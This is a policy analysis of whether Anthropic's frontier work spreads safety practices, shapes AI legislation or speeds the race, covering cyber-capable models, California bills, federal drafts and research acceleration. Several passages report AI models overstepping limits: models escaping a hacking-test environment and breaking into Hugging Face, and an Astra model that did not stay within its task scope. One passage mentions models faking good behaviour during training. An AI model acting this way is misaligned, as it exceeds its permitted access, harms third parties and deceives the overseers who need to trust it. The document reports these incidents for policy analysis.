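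It's much less clear that OpenAI learned this from Anthropic. Online services have screened content for years, and two companies with the same problem could easily arrive at the same kind of filter. OpenAI presents its safeguards as a response to its own framework and tests. The companies also may not need to copy each other on everything. OpenAI says it is working with industry partners on a common system for rating jailbreaks, the tricks that get a model past its safeguards. A shared standard could spread a practice faster than imitation would, and no company would have to adopt it first.

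OpenAI has also adopted a safety practice that requires a lot of computing power. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring of models in training and testing uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. OpenAI adopted this practice after its own models had broken into another company, without Anthropic first reducing the computing power it required.

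### Restraint: Mythos Preview and Astra

Withholding a product is the hardest safety practice to get other developers to copy, because a rival can profit when someone else holds back. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would not release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because the model was too good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Instead, it set up Project Glasswing, which let Apple, Google, Microsoft and dozens of other organisations use the model to find and repair flaws in their own systems and in widely used open-source software. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic's new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, Anthropic offered participants $100 million in credits and gave $4 million to open-source security. The model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years.

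Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, saw a case for calling Glasswing the company's founding thesis in action, because a cautious developer had reached a dangerous ability first and was using its head start for defence. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, called Glasswing "a big deal, and really necessary", and thought that in about six months openly available models would be as good at finding bugs as the leading models. A head start of that length is useful only if the defenders patch quickly.

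OpenAI seemed to follow about a week later, when it offered a new model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to vetted security companies and researchers. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Counters Anthropic's Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch* described this as "a similar logic", and Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) said it came "hot on the heels" of Mythos Preview.

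But the two companies restricted different things. Anthropic withheld its strongest model, Mythos Preview, from the public. OpenAI's next cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was a version of GPT-5.5 with fewer guardrails for approved defenders, while anyone could use ordinary GPT-5.5 with its guardrails on. The underlying model was about as dangerous as Anthropic's. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, GPT-5.5 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in three, which is hardly a difference with so few attempts. If OpenAI had been copying Anthropic's restraint, it would have withheld GPT-5.5 instead of selling it.

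Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's approach. On June 9 it announced Fable 5, a Mythos-class model for the general public, with protections that pass some risky questions to an older model. It offered the less restricted Mythos 5 to existing users of Mythos Preview, a programme it had just widened to more than 200 companies and governments. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) says the companies are "converging" on selective access and notes that OpenAI already had a two-tier system. Anthropic copied OpenAI here, or at least the two converged, but the practice they ended up sharing was the one that let both sell their newest models widely.

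Selective access also benefits companies commercially. Axios reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic to let them use Mythos Preview, and that restricting the models let both companies earn money from them while considering selling shares to the public. Warning that a model is too dangerous to release also advertises how capable it is. *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models*, an article from the law firm CMS, acknowledges that sceptics will call such warnings publicity stunts, but points out that the UK institute's tests supported Anthropic's account of what the model could do. A warning can be accurate and still be good publicity. The profit may help selective access spread, because it gives rivals a reason to copy the practice even if they don't care about safety. For the same reason, its spread is little evidence of whether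 companies would copy a restraint that loses money.

OpenAI's conduct in August 2026 is a better test of that. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "Critical" threshold of its Preparedness Framework. A model meets that threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI stopped any internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also paused a form of training on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and held back its largest planned training run until August 28. Fadilpašić reported in *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* (2026) that Astra went on sale in early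 September, with its most advanced hacking abilities reserved for a small group of testers.

OpenAI gave two reasons for slowing down, and neither was Anthropic's example. The first was Astra's performance in its tests. The second was an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from the test environment during a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That incident gave OpenAI enough reason to be careful, whatever its competitors were doing. Fortune (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model were responsible, and that OpenAI had deactivated the unreleased one. Astra was not involved.

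OpenAI's silence about Anthropic is weak evidence that it wasn't copying Anthropic, because a company is unlikely to credit its main rival for a safety decision. The order of events is stronger evidence. OpenAI did not withhold GPT-5.5 in the weeks after Glasswing, when Anthropic's example was fresh, but it did slow down once its own models had caused harm and it had found warning signs in its own tests. The two companies were most likely responding to the same danger at different times.

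Anthropic may still have had an indirect influence. OpenAI acted under a framework that it had published three months after Anthropic's, and which set out in advance what OpenAI should do about a model at the Critical threshold. If Anthropic's example helped prompt that framework in 2023, Anthropic deserves some of the credit for the pause in August 2026. OpenAI might have paused after the break-in anyway, though perhaps with less idea of what to do next.

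Restraint did not spread quickly from OpenAI to Anthropic either. Later in August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic had no plans to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but was not slowing development broadly. Anthropic told Axios that the model was one of many exploratory versions it never meant to sell, so keeping it in-house was ordinary practice rather than a sacrifice. In September OpenAI held back again. Kobie (2026), in *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*, reported that OpenAI would not release the next Astra model because it had not stayed within the scope of its tasks. Although people don't usually think of OpenAI as the good example, by then it had recently given up more than Anthropic by slowing down.

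### Looser standards can spread too

If rivals take note when a respected company tightens its policy, they may also take note when the company loosens it. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, argue that AI is especially vulnerable to this kind of drift because it has no mature safety standard, so whatever the industry currently does becomes the baseline. Their example is the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers had seen the seals on the shuttle's rocket boosters erode on earlier flights. Without anyone having to be reckless, each safe landing made the damage look more acceptable, until those who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that it was unsafe. Barkett and colleagues chose disasters as their cases, and acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly.

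This drift can spread from one company to another when frameworks measure a company's risk against its competitors'. Stelling and colleagues found that several frameworks do this. If one company lowers its safeguards, the standard for the others falls too, even if their policies don't change. Anthropic's policy already contained a clause that might let it lower its safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones. Google DeepMind added a provision for comparing its risks with competitors' in its third framework, in 2025. Nothing shows that Google DeepMind took the idea from Anthropic, but if Anthropic deserves credit for the spread of frameworks, this part could have spread in the same way.

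Other weakening of safety policies in 2025 is harder to connect with Anthropic. Between February and August, xAI dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards, and changed "would" to "may" throughout its policy. Google DeepMind's policy had given a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example of dangerously fast AI research. The company replaced this with a vaguer comparison to historical rates. These changes came before version 3 of the RSP, in which Anthropic removed its implied promise to pause if it could not keep risks acceptable, so rivals loosened their policies without that example to follow.

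Williams and Freund worry that version 3 will make it easier for other developers to drop their promises to pause, since they can point to Anthropic if the company that wrote the first framework says such a promise is unrealistic. They would prefer rivals to copy the new parts of the policy, especially the risk reports, which no other frontier developer published in a comparable form in March 2026. Stelling and colleagues credit Anthropic with explaining its reasons at length, which xAI and Google DeepMind had not done. But a well-argued case for dropping a promise is also easier for rivals to reuse than an unexplained change.

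OpenAI's behavior since then is the clearest evidence of how a rival has responded, and it doesn't fit the fear. Six months after version 3, OpenAI kept its Critical threshold, stopped work that fell short of it and said it would extend its framework. But the Hugging Face break-in gave OpenAI an unusually strong reason to be strict, so this is poor evidence about what Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI will do in a year without such an incident. Agreements may also come to matter more than example, because a company that acts together with its main rivals has less to fear from going first. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one such agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits its six signatories to four layers of safety controls and audits.

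Version 3 does include one promise that could help a race to the top. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's safeguards work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided it can do so at a similar cost. Williams and Freund want other companies to promise the same. The cost condition is sensible for a business, but it leaves out expensive safeguards, which competition is least likely to spread on its own.

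## Does building frontier models bring influence over law and public debate?

Competition is unlikely to spread expensive safeguards, but a law can impose them on every developer at once. Anthropic hopes that building frontier models helps it bring about such laws. A developer has information nobody else has, because it sees what its newest models can do before any outsider and keeps records of how people use them. It is also credible when it says a safety rule is affordable, if it already follows the rule and still makes money.

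*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes the theory as leading on AI to get "a seat at the table in Washington". A developer with that seat can publish data, advise officials, or campaign for and against bills. Being at the frontier matters most for publishing, since a company without advanced models has no test results to share, and least for campaigning, which anyone with money or a following can do.

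### Publishing data and advising officials

Disclosure is the easiest part of this influence to defend as a public benefit. Besides its system cards and risk reports, Anthropic publishes the Economic Index, which tracks how people use Claude for work. A university could not compile it without the company's records. In early 2025, Anthropic commented on a draft report by a California working group. It offered the index as its contribution to research on AI's economic effects and called transparency "a low-cost, high-impact means of growing the evidence base".

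Disclosure can also work as a warning. In an August 2024 letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, Anthropic (2024) wrote that its work with biodefence and cybersecurity experts suggested serious misuse was perhaps one to three years away. Twenty months later it withheld Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. For cybersecurity, at least, the forecast held up well, although a company can more easily predict a dangerous ability when it is one of the few trying to build more capable models.

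The main weakness of voluntary disclosure is that the company selects what to disclose. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). California now requires every large developer to publish a safety framework and to report on new models. Anthropic's disclosures therefore add something only where they go further than the law, or if Anthropic helped get the law passed.

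Advising officials in private leaves fewer records. Anthropic told Platformer that before announcing Mythos Preview, it briefed senior US officials on the model's offensive and defensive capabilities. The officials included staff from the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government body that tests new models. Anthropic also offered to help the government evaluate the model, though Platformer could not tell whether anyone had accepted.

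Only Anthropic could have given that briefing in that much detail. But its value depends on how soon officials would otherwise have learned the same thing, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did nearly as well in the UK AI Security Institute's tests soon afterwards. So the warning probably gave the government weeks or months of extra notice rather than years.

### California: a veto, then a law

Campaigning is easier to assess because bills have texts and dates. California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to adopt safety and security protocols and undergo audits. If a model contributed to a disaster, a court could have considered the quality of the developer's protocol when deciding whether the developer was liable.

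Anthropic first wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it. It mainly objected to the combination of enforcement before any harm had occurred and prescriptive guidance from a new state agency, the Frontier Model Division. It also disliked requiring cloud companies to identify their customers, the short deadlines for reporting incidents, and whistleblower protections that it thought people could abuse.

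In August, an Assembly committee removed the Frontier Model Division and substantially narrowed enforcement before harm occurred, but left the cloud, reporting and whistleblower provisions alone. Anthropic thought the result was about halfway between the original bill and the version it had asked for. It told Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though it was not certain. It also said the bill probably placed a feasible burden on "companies like ours", and only a frontier developer can give that kind of testimony. Newsom still vetoed the bill in September.

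The committee's changes match Anthropic's central objection closely enough that Anthropic probably deserves a good share of the credit or blame for them, though it was far from the only critic. House Science Committee Democrats (2024), writing to the Assembly's speaker, acknowledged the amendments but still saw substantial problems with the bill's underlying construct. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024) called the requirements premature and asked for a veto. Anthropic's defenders could say that a softer bill had a better chance of becoming law, and Anthropic itself thought the bill had attracted so much opposition partly because its supporters had given too little attention to unnecessary burdens. That is plausible, but the governor vetoed the softer bill, so the changes didn't produce a law that year.

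Newsom then assembled a working group of academics and industry experts, who recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". Wiener's next bill, SB 53, applied this approach mainly by requiring disclosure. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill on September 8, 2025, and listed its main requirements for large developers: publish a safety framework, report on catastrophic risk before deploying a powerful new model, tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. A developer that breaks its published commitments faces fines.

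SB 53 became law three weeks later. It resembles what Anthropic had asked for in 2024, when it listed transparency first among the essential parts of any regulation. But the working group had recommended disclosure, Wiener had written the bill, and several frontier developers already followed similar practices. Anthropic's endorsement came late in the process and may have reassured some legislators that a company covered by the bill could accept it. But Anthropic's cautious support had not been enough to save SB 1047. The differences between the bills explain their different outcomes better than the change in Anthropic's tone does.

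The law that passed was also the less demanding of the two. Anthropic had warned in 2024 that if the law required only transparency, companies could "declare very weak safety and security practices" and face little more than public disapproval. SB 53's fines partly address this concern, but they mostly apply when a company breaks its own framework, not when it writes a weak one. In its endorsement, Anthropic asked for later improvements, including more detail about tests and the power for regulators to update the rules.

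### From the Advanced AI Framework to a draft bill

By June 2026 Anthropic wanted the federal government to require much more than disclosure. In its *Advanced AI Framework*, Anthropic (2026) proposed duties for any developer that trains models with more than 10^25 computing operations and either earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The developer would have to test for four dangers: biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. It would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, and an independent evaluator would publish a review of the report. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block or deter models that pose significant catastrophic risks, but it offered a range of options for this without choosing one.

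The framework also covers preparations unrelated to developers' conduct, such as screening orders for synthetic DNA, stockpiling reusable respirators and speeding up repairs to vulnerable software. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay Amodei published alongside the framework, compares politicians facing AI to Treebeard, Tolkien's walking tree, who takes a day to say hello. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted President Trump's executive order on AI to go further and require testing.

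Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a draft AI bill by June 4, shortly before Anthropic's framework, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. On July 23, Obernolte and Scott Franklin introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its sponsors. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) lists model cards, risk-management frameworks, independent audits and incident reporting among the bill's requirements.

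These overlap heavily with Anthropic's proposals, but others were proposing much the same things. OpenAI also published a governance framework in June, which the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes as including severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and a stronger CAISI. Two rival developers and a bipartisan group of lawmakers arrived at similar ideas within weeks, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the bill came from Anthropic.

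Anthropic's influence is easier to see in a confidential draft bill that it had been circulating in Congress, which Politico released on October 16. Anthropic's spokesperson said the bill "represents the proposals" in the June framework. The table compares the framework with the draft as described in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

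| | June framework | October draft |
|---|---|---|
| How serious a risk could justify blocking a model | A significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| Sources of that risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
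| Other grounds for blocking | Missing reports, or an evaluator without enough independence, time or access | None |
| Evaluators | No financial interest in the developer; government to explore licensing | Register with the Commerce Department; the developer may pay them if the fee doesn't depend on the results |
| State laws | Override them only alongside a rigorous federal regime, and narrowly | Override some of them |

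The spokesperson's description has some basis. The framework said lawmakers could begin with a lighter touch, and one of its options required the government to go to court before blocking a model. But the drafters repeatedly chose the weaker option. The word "imminent" matters most, because it is hard to prove that a disaster is imminent before anyone has used the model to cause one.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's draft. Hashim called it "much weaker" than the FRONTIER Act and worried that passing it would forestall stronger rules later. He also argued that it might make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it is today. This argument has some support, because the government has already used export controls to order a suspension of all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, as Anthropic announced. It is unclear whether the draft would have legally removed that power.

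Within four days, Anthropic said it would rewrite part of the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. In December Amodei gave a fuller explanation, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) summarises. He said that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language reflecting Anthropic's approach, that his team had gone beyond its intended task, and that he had not read the text himself.

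Amodei's account is a weak defence of Anthropic's judgment, but it is about the best evidence there is of the company's influence. If it is right, congressional offices asked an AI developer to draft the legal language for its own regulation. Very few outside groups get such a request, and Anthropic used it to propose something milder than the bill those offices already had.

### The "Pace the Frontier" essays

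Amodei had asked for much stronger measures a month before the leak. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because of the Hugging Face break-in in July. He proposed that each frontier developer give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and that the United States try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

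Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators and has since begun working with them. Other companies' response is harder to interpret. On September 29, about two weeks after the essay appeared, Anthropic and five other companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocated similar steps across the industry. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary and lists board oversight among its provisions. Basu reads its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves", which would not amount to a plan to slow down.

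Anthropic may well have influenced the accord's provisions on outside checks, but others were already moving in the same direction. The Hugging Face break-in had alarmed the whole industry. *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), an open letter whose title Amodei echoed in his own, had asked the US government to support an international effort to pace automated AI development, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed it.

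At the end of November, Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and broader pacing of frontier development. The speed limit would be a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a developer could use a much more capable model to help build its successors. The government would be able to block the public release or internal use of a model that posed an unacceptable risk.

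Amodei's position on state laws also differed from the October draft's. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal bill should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the bill should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, usually a harsh critic of Anthropic's strategy, strongly agrees.

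In 2025 Amodei publicly opposed an attempt in Congress to stop states from regulating AI without replacing state rules with federal ones. The Senate voted the measure down 99 to 1, so it would be hard to argue that any one opponent made the difference.

Nothing has come of the November proposals yet, which is unsurprising after only days. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that they met a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Even if Congress adopted the waiting period, it might have little effect. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, with a lot of uncertainty. He welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait, and would prefer to pause AI research and development while the United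 States negotiates with China.

### The dispute with the Pentagon

Refusing the demands of a government that won't listen is different from persuading a receptive one. In July 2025 Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Defense Department, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for national security customers, but it still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

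Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) draws on the court's opinion to recount the dispute. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. He met Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on February 24 and gave the company three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26. On March 3, Hegseth formally determined that using Claude in the department's systems posed a significant supply chain risk. Three days later, the department ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

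The department relied on two legal designations, so Anthropic sued in two courts. It won in San Francisco in August, where the judge found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising its views on AI (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar the use of Anthropic's products for defence work. Anthropic said it was considering further review.

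The majority held that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered necessary. A developer's control over how its model behaves gives it leverage over customers, but the court treated that control as a legitimate reason for the customer to get rid of the model.

Anthropic's refusal is good evidence of its character, since the company kept its prohibitions even though it lost a major customer. But the refusal didn't change the Pentagon's policy. The department could buy from other developers, and the main effect may have been to give the military a supplier with fewer objections. Anthropic kept some access to the administration. Four days after the appeals court ruled against it, Anthropic was one of the six companies that signed the accord at the White House.

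### Capture, and lobbying in the other direction

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan. Amodei had already addressed such accusations in his September essay, where he wrote that Anthropic had kept advocating regulation even when people accused it of capture, hype or "doomerism".

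Anthropic's proposals don't fit well with the classic form of capture, in which large companies ask for costly rules because their small competitors can't afford to follow them. Its June framework exempts any developer below both the revenue and the spending thresholds, and Anthropic praised SB 53 for exempting startups. A subtler and more convincing charge is that when a company asks lawmakers to require what it already does, the law costs it very little and costs its rivals more. Anthropic wrote that SB 53 would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed.

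The reply to the charge of capture is that a rule can help both Anthropic and the public, and that the purpose is to write good practice into law. That is reasonable, but it means Anthropic's support for a rule that places almost no burden on it isn't much evidence of public spirit. Its support for a waiting period is somewhat better evidence, because the wait would slow its own research, though its American rivals would have to wait too. The best evidence for the charge is the October draft, which required less of Anthropic than the FRONTIER Act did.

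Other developers have used the same position to oppose regulation. ThePrint reported that Google and Meta sent Wiener letters expressing concern about SB 1047, and Meta warned that the bill could make California unfavourable to AI development. OpenAI thought that the federal government should regulate AI and that the bill created an uncertain legal environment. All three could claim inside knowledge of what frontier models do and what compliance costs. A legislator who deferred to frontier developers in August 2024 would have heard qualified support from one and objections from three.

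Influence is therefore a benefit of having Anthropic at the frontier only if Anthropic uses it better than the companies that would replace it. That was fairly clear in 2024 but is less clear now, because OpenAI has published its own proposals for mandatory oversight and, according to Axios, Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's September call for a slowdown. Anthropic may have helped change their minds, or they may have changed them because of the Hugging Face break-in.

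### People who build no models

Many of the ideas in these bills came from people who had not built a frontier model. Campaign groups, including the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, sponsored SB 1047, and Newsom's working group supplied the principle behind SB 53. METR came up with the frontier safety frameworks that SB 53 made compulsory. The AI Futures Project wrote about waiting periods before Amodei recommended one.

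Outsiders have influenced Anthropic too. Safety advocates with no access to its models read the leaked draft and, in less than a week, got the company to promise to revise it. *Anthropic's leaked AI bill sparks backlash* (Gold, 2026) described the company, long seen as the safety-promoting developer, as "on the defensive". Its reputation for safety gave it influence, but critics could also put pressure on it by threatening that reputation.

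The main thing outsiders lack is information. Without the developers' own tests, campaigners in 2024 had to argue largely from forecasts, and opponents could call their bill premature. Mythos Preview and the Hugging Face break-in made the dangers much easier to demonstrate. This strengthens the case for having some frontier developer that discloses what it finds. But a law requiring disclosure, with evaluators who can check it, would provide much of the same evidence whichever company led.

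Former employees fall somewhere in between. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, used to work at OpenAI, and people take his forecasts more seriously because of it. He can now recommend a pause that no frontier company is willing to propose. But his inside knowledge goes out of date quickly at the present pace of development.

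## Does one more careful developer make the race safer or faster?

Anthropic is partly responsible for that pace. In its February risk report, it concedes that even if its own models do little direct harm, its work may help other developers build equally dangerous systems sooner and without equally good safeguards. It calls the ways this can happen *acceleration dynamics*. They matter a great deal to the case for being at the frontier, because a company could run its own models safely and still leave the world with less time to prepare.

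### How one developer speeds up the others

The most direct way is distillation. A rival sends Claude a huge number of questions, collects the answers, and trains its own model to imitate them. The copy can pick up much of Claude's skill but none of the classifiers and account checks, which run on Anthropic's servers. The rival can also discard all of Claude's refusals. Anthropic's August risk report, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, defines a distillation attack as the unauthorised, systematic extraction of a model's outputs by someone who gets around controls such as regional restrictions.

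Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) lists distillation among seven kinds of misuse that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one distillation case involved its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. Linford's *The attacks on Claude, caught and disclosed in daylight* (2026) puts the total at nearly 200 million exchanges.

Companies do copy Claude on a large scale, but it's harder to say how much this accelerates them. We can't infer from the number of exchanges how much the copies improved, and the same companies could have copied OpenAI's models if Claude had not existed. Anthropic therefore adds only the difference between copying Claude and copying the next best model, which grows with Anthropic's lead.

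Preventing distillation also hurts honest users. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic can show them only a less informative version of a model's reasoning, although the full version would help them see what the model is doing.

Rivals can also learn Anthropic's methods. Someone might leak them, or a competitor might work out from Claude's behaviour roughly how Anthropic trained it. Even just knowing that an approach works lets a company spend money on it with less fear of failure. Very little public evidence exists about this, since a company that has learned a rival's secret is unlikely to announce it. The worst case would be theft of a whole model, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic's security still treats attacks by nation states as out of scope. Other developers also use Claude for their own AI research, although Anthropic's terms forbid it.

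When Anthropic shows that frontier models sell, investors also become more willing to fund every company that makes them. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025, and at an annual rate of 8-fold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold, so the combined growth rate rose largely because Anthropic made up more of the total. Some of Anthropic's customers would otherwise have bought from a rival, so not all of its revenue is extra money for the industry, but some of it very likely is.

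Anthropic says that reserving computing power encourages suppliers to build more, which eventually helps every developer. In the short run, it could well hold rivals back, because factories can make only so many chips and rivals can't use the ones Anthropic has reserved. Anthropic's commitments total roughly $800 billion, which is large enough for both effects to matter.

Finally, companies may work harder when they fall behind. Mowshowitz adds this to Anthropic's list and thinks it is clearly having a large effect on OpenAI. The public evidence is more mixed. OpenAI offered its first restricted cyber model about a week after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which looks like a reaction. But training a model takes longer than a week, so Anthropic can at most have hurried the launch. And in August, when Anthropic probably had the stronger models, OpenAI delayed its largest training run.

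Another check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks into one scale. If falling behind had made OpenAI much faster, its scores should have risen faster after Anthropic caught up. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that a pseudonymous author started in 2024, finds one clear speed-up at OpenAI, in 2024, and roughly steady progress after it. The data are sparse and leave out unreleased models, and steady progress might have taken more and more effort. Still, they show no sign that Anthropic's success has greatly increased OpenAI's pace.

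### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Anthropic's own pace is better documented. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks.

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the fullest account of the method. A METR team equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time employees spent eleven weeks at Anthropic from August 12, interviewing about fifteen of the company's employees and examining internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free.

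The estimate rests mainly on AECI, Anthropic's own version of the ECI. METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the earlier period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR says it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

When METR included models from all developers, its estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. Including internal models also changes the estimate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's earlier estimate was about 1.7, and that counting its newer internal models raised it to 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress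 jumped once, with Mythos, without a lasting change of pace.

METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI doing part of the research. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

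nostalgebraist proposes a less alarming explanation. OpenAI's pace roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. AI agents were too weak at the time to have caused that. Anthropic had no such jump in 2024, and its later one looks similar, so it might simply have got the same benefit from the same technique a year late. METR agrees that factors other than AI assistance probably contributed in late 2025.

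These two explanations lead to different forecasts. If Anthropic was catching up on a technique, the change was a one-off and its pace should now hold steady. If AI is doing the research, each better model should help build the next one faster. A year of scores is too little to decide between them. METR had other evidence, but Anthropic redacted more than half of what METR found most informative. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's private estimate in August was also just below two, although METR criticised how the public version of that risk report described the speed-up.

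Anthropic's reason for the redactions was that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also has a commercial interest in withholding that information, but the reason is plausible. It also means that two of Anthropic's aims conflict, because telling the world more about how AI speeds up research may teach its rivals to do the same.

METR's estimate shows that a safety-minded company is advancing the frontier quickly, but not how much faster other developers are moving as a result.

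### Is faster more dangerous?

Faster development would bring both AI's benefits and its dangers sooner. In a footnote, Anthropic gives three reasons why acceleration might raise risk and three reasons why it might lower it.

The first reason to think faster progress raises risk is that researchers get less time with systems that are capable enough to be informative but not yet very dangerous. This seems right, because outside researchers often work on models that are a year or two old, and if models improve twice as fast, those models are twice as far behind the newest ones. AI can also speed up safety research, which would make up for some of the lost time. But METR's evidence is about well-specified tasks, and much of safety research is working out what to measure.

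Developers also get less time to improve their safeguards by trial and error. Mowshowitz recounts, for example, that Anthropic had filters to keep certain transcripts of models faking good behaviour out of its training data, but the filters were faulty for several generations of models before anyone noticed. If noticing such a mistake takes a fixed number of months, a company that trains models twice as fast will build the mistake into twice as many of them.

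The rest of the world also has less time to understand AI, adapt to it and regulate it. California took more than a year to go from introducing SB 1047 to signing SB 53, and Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. AI may help legislators draft bills, but it does much less to speed up hearings, elections or court cases.

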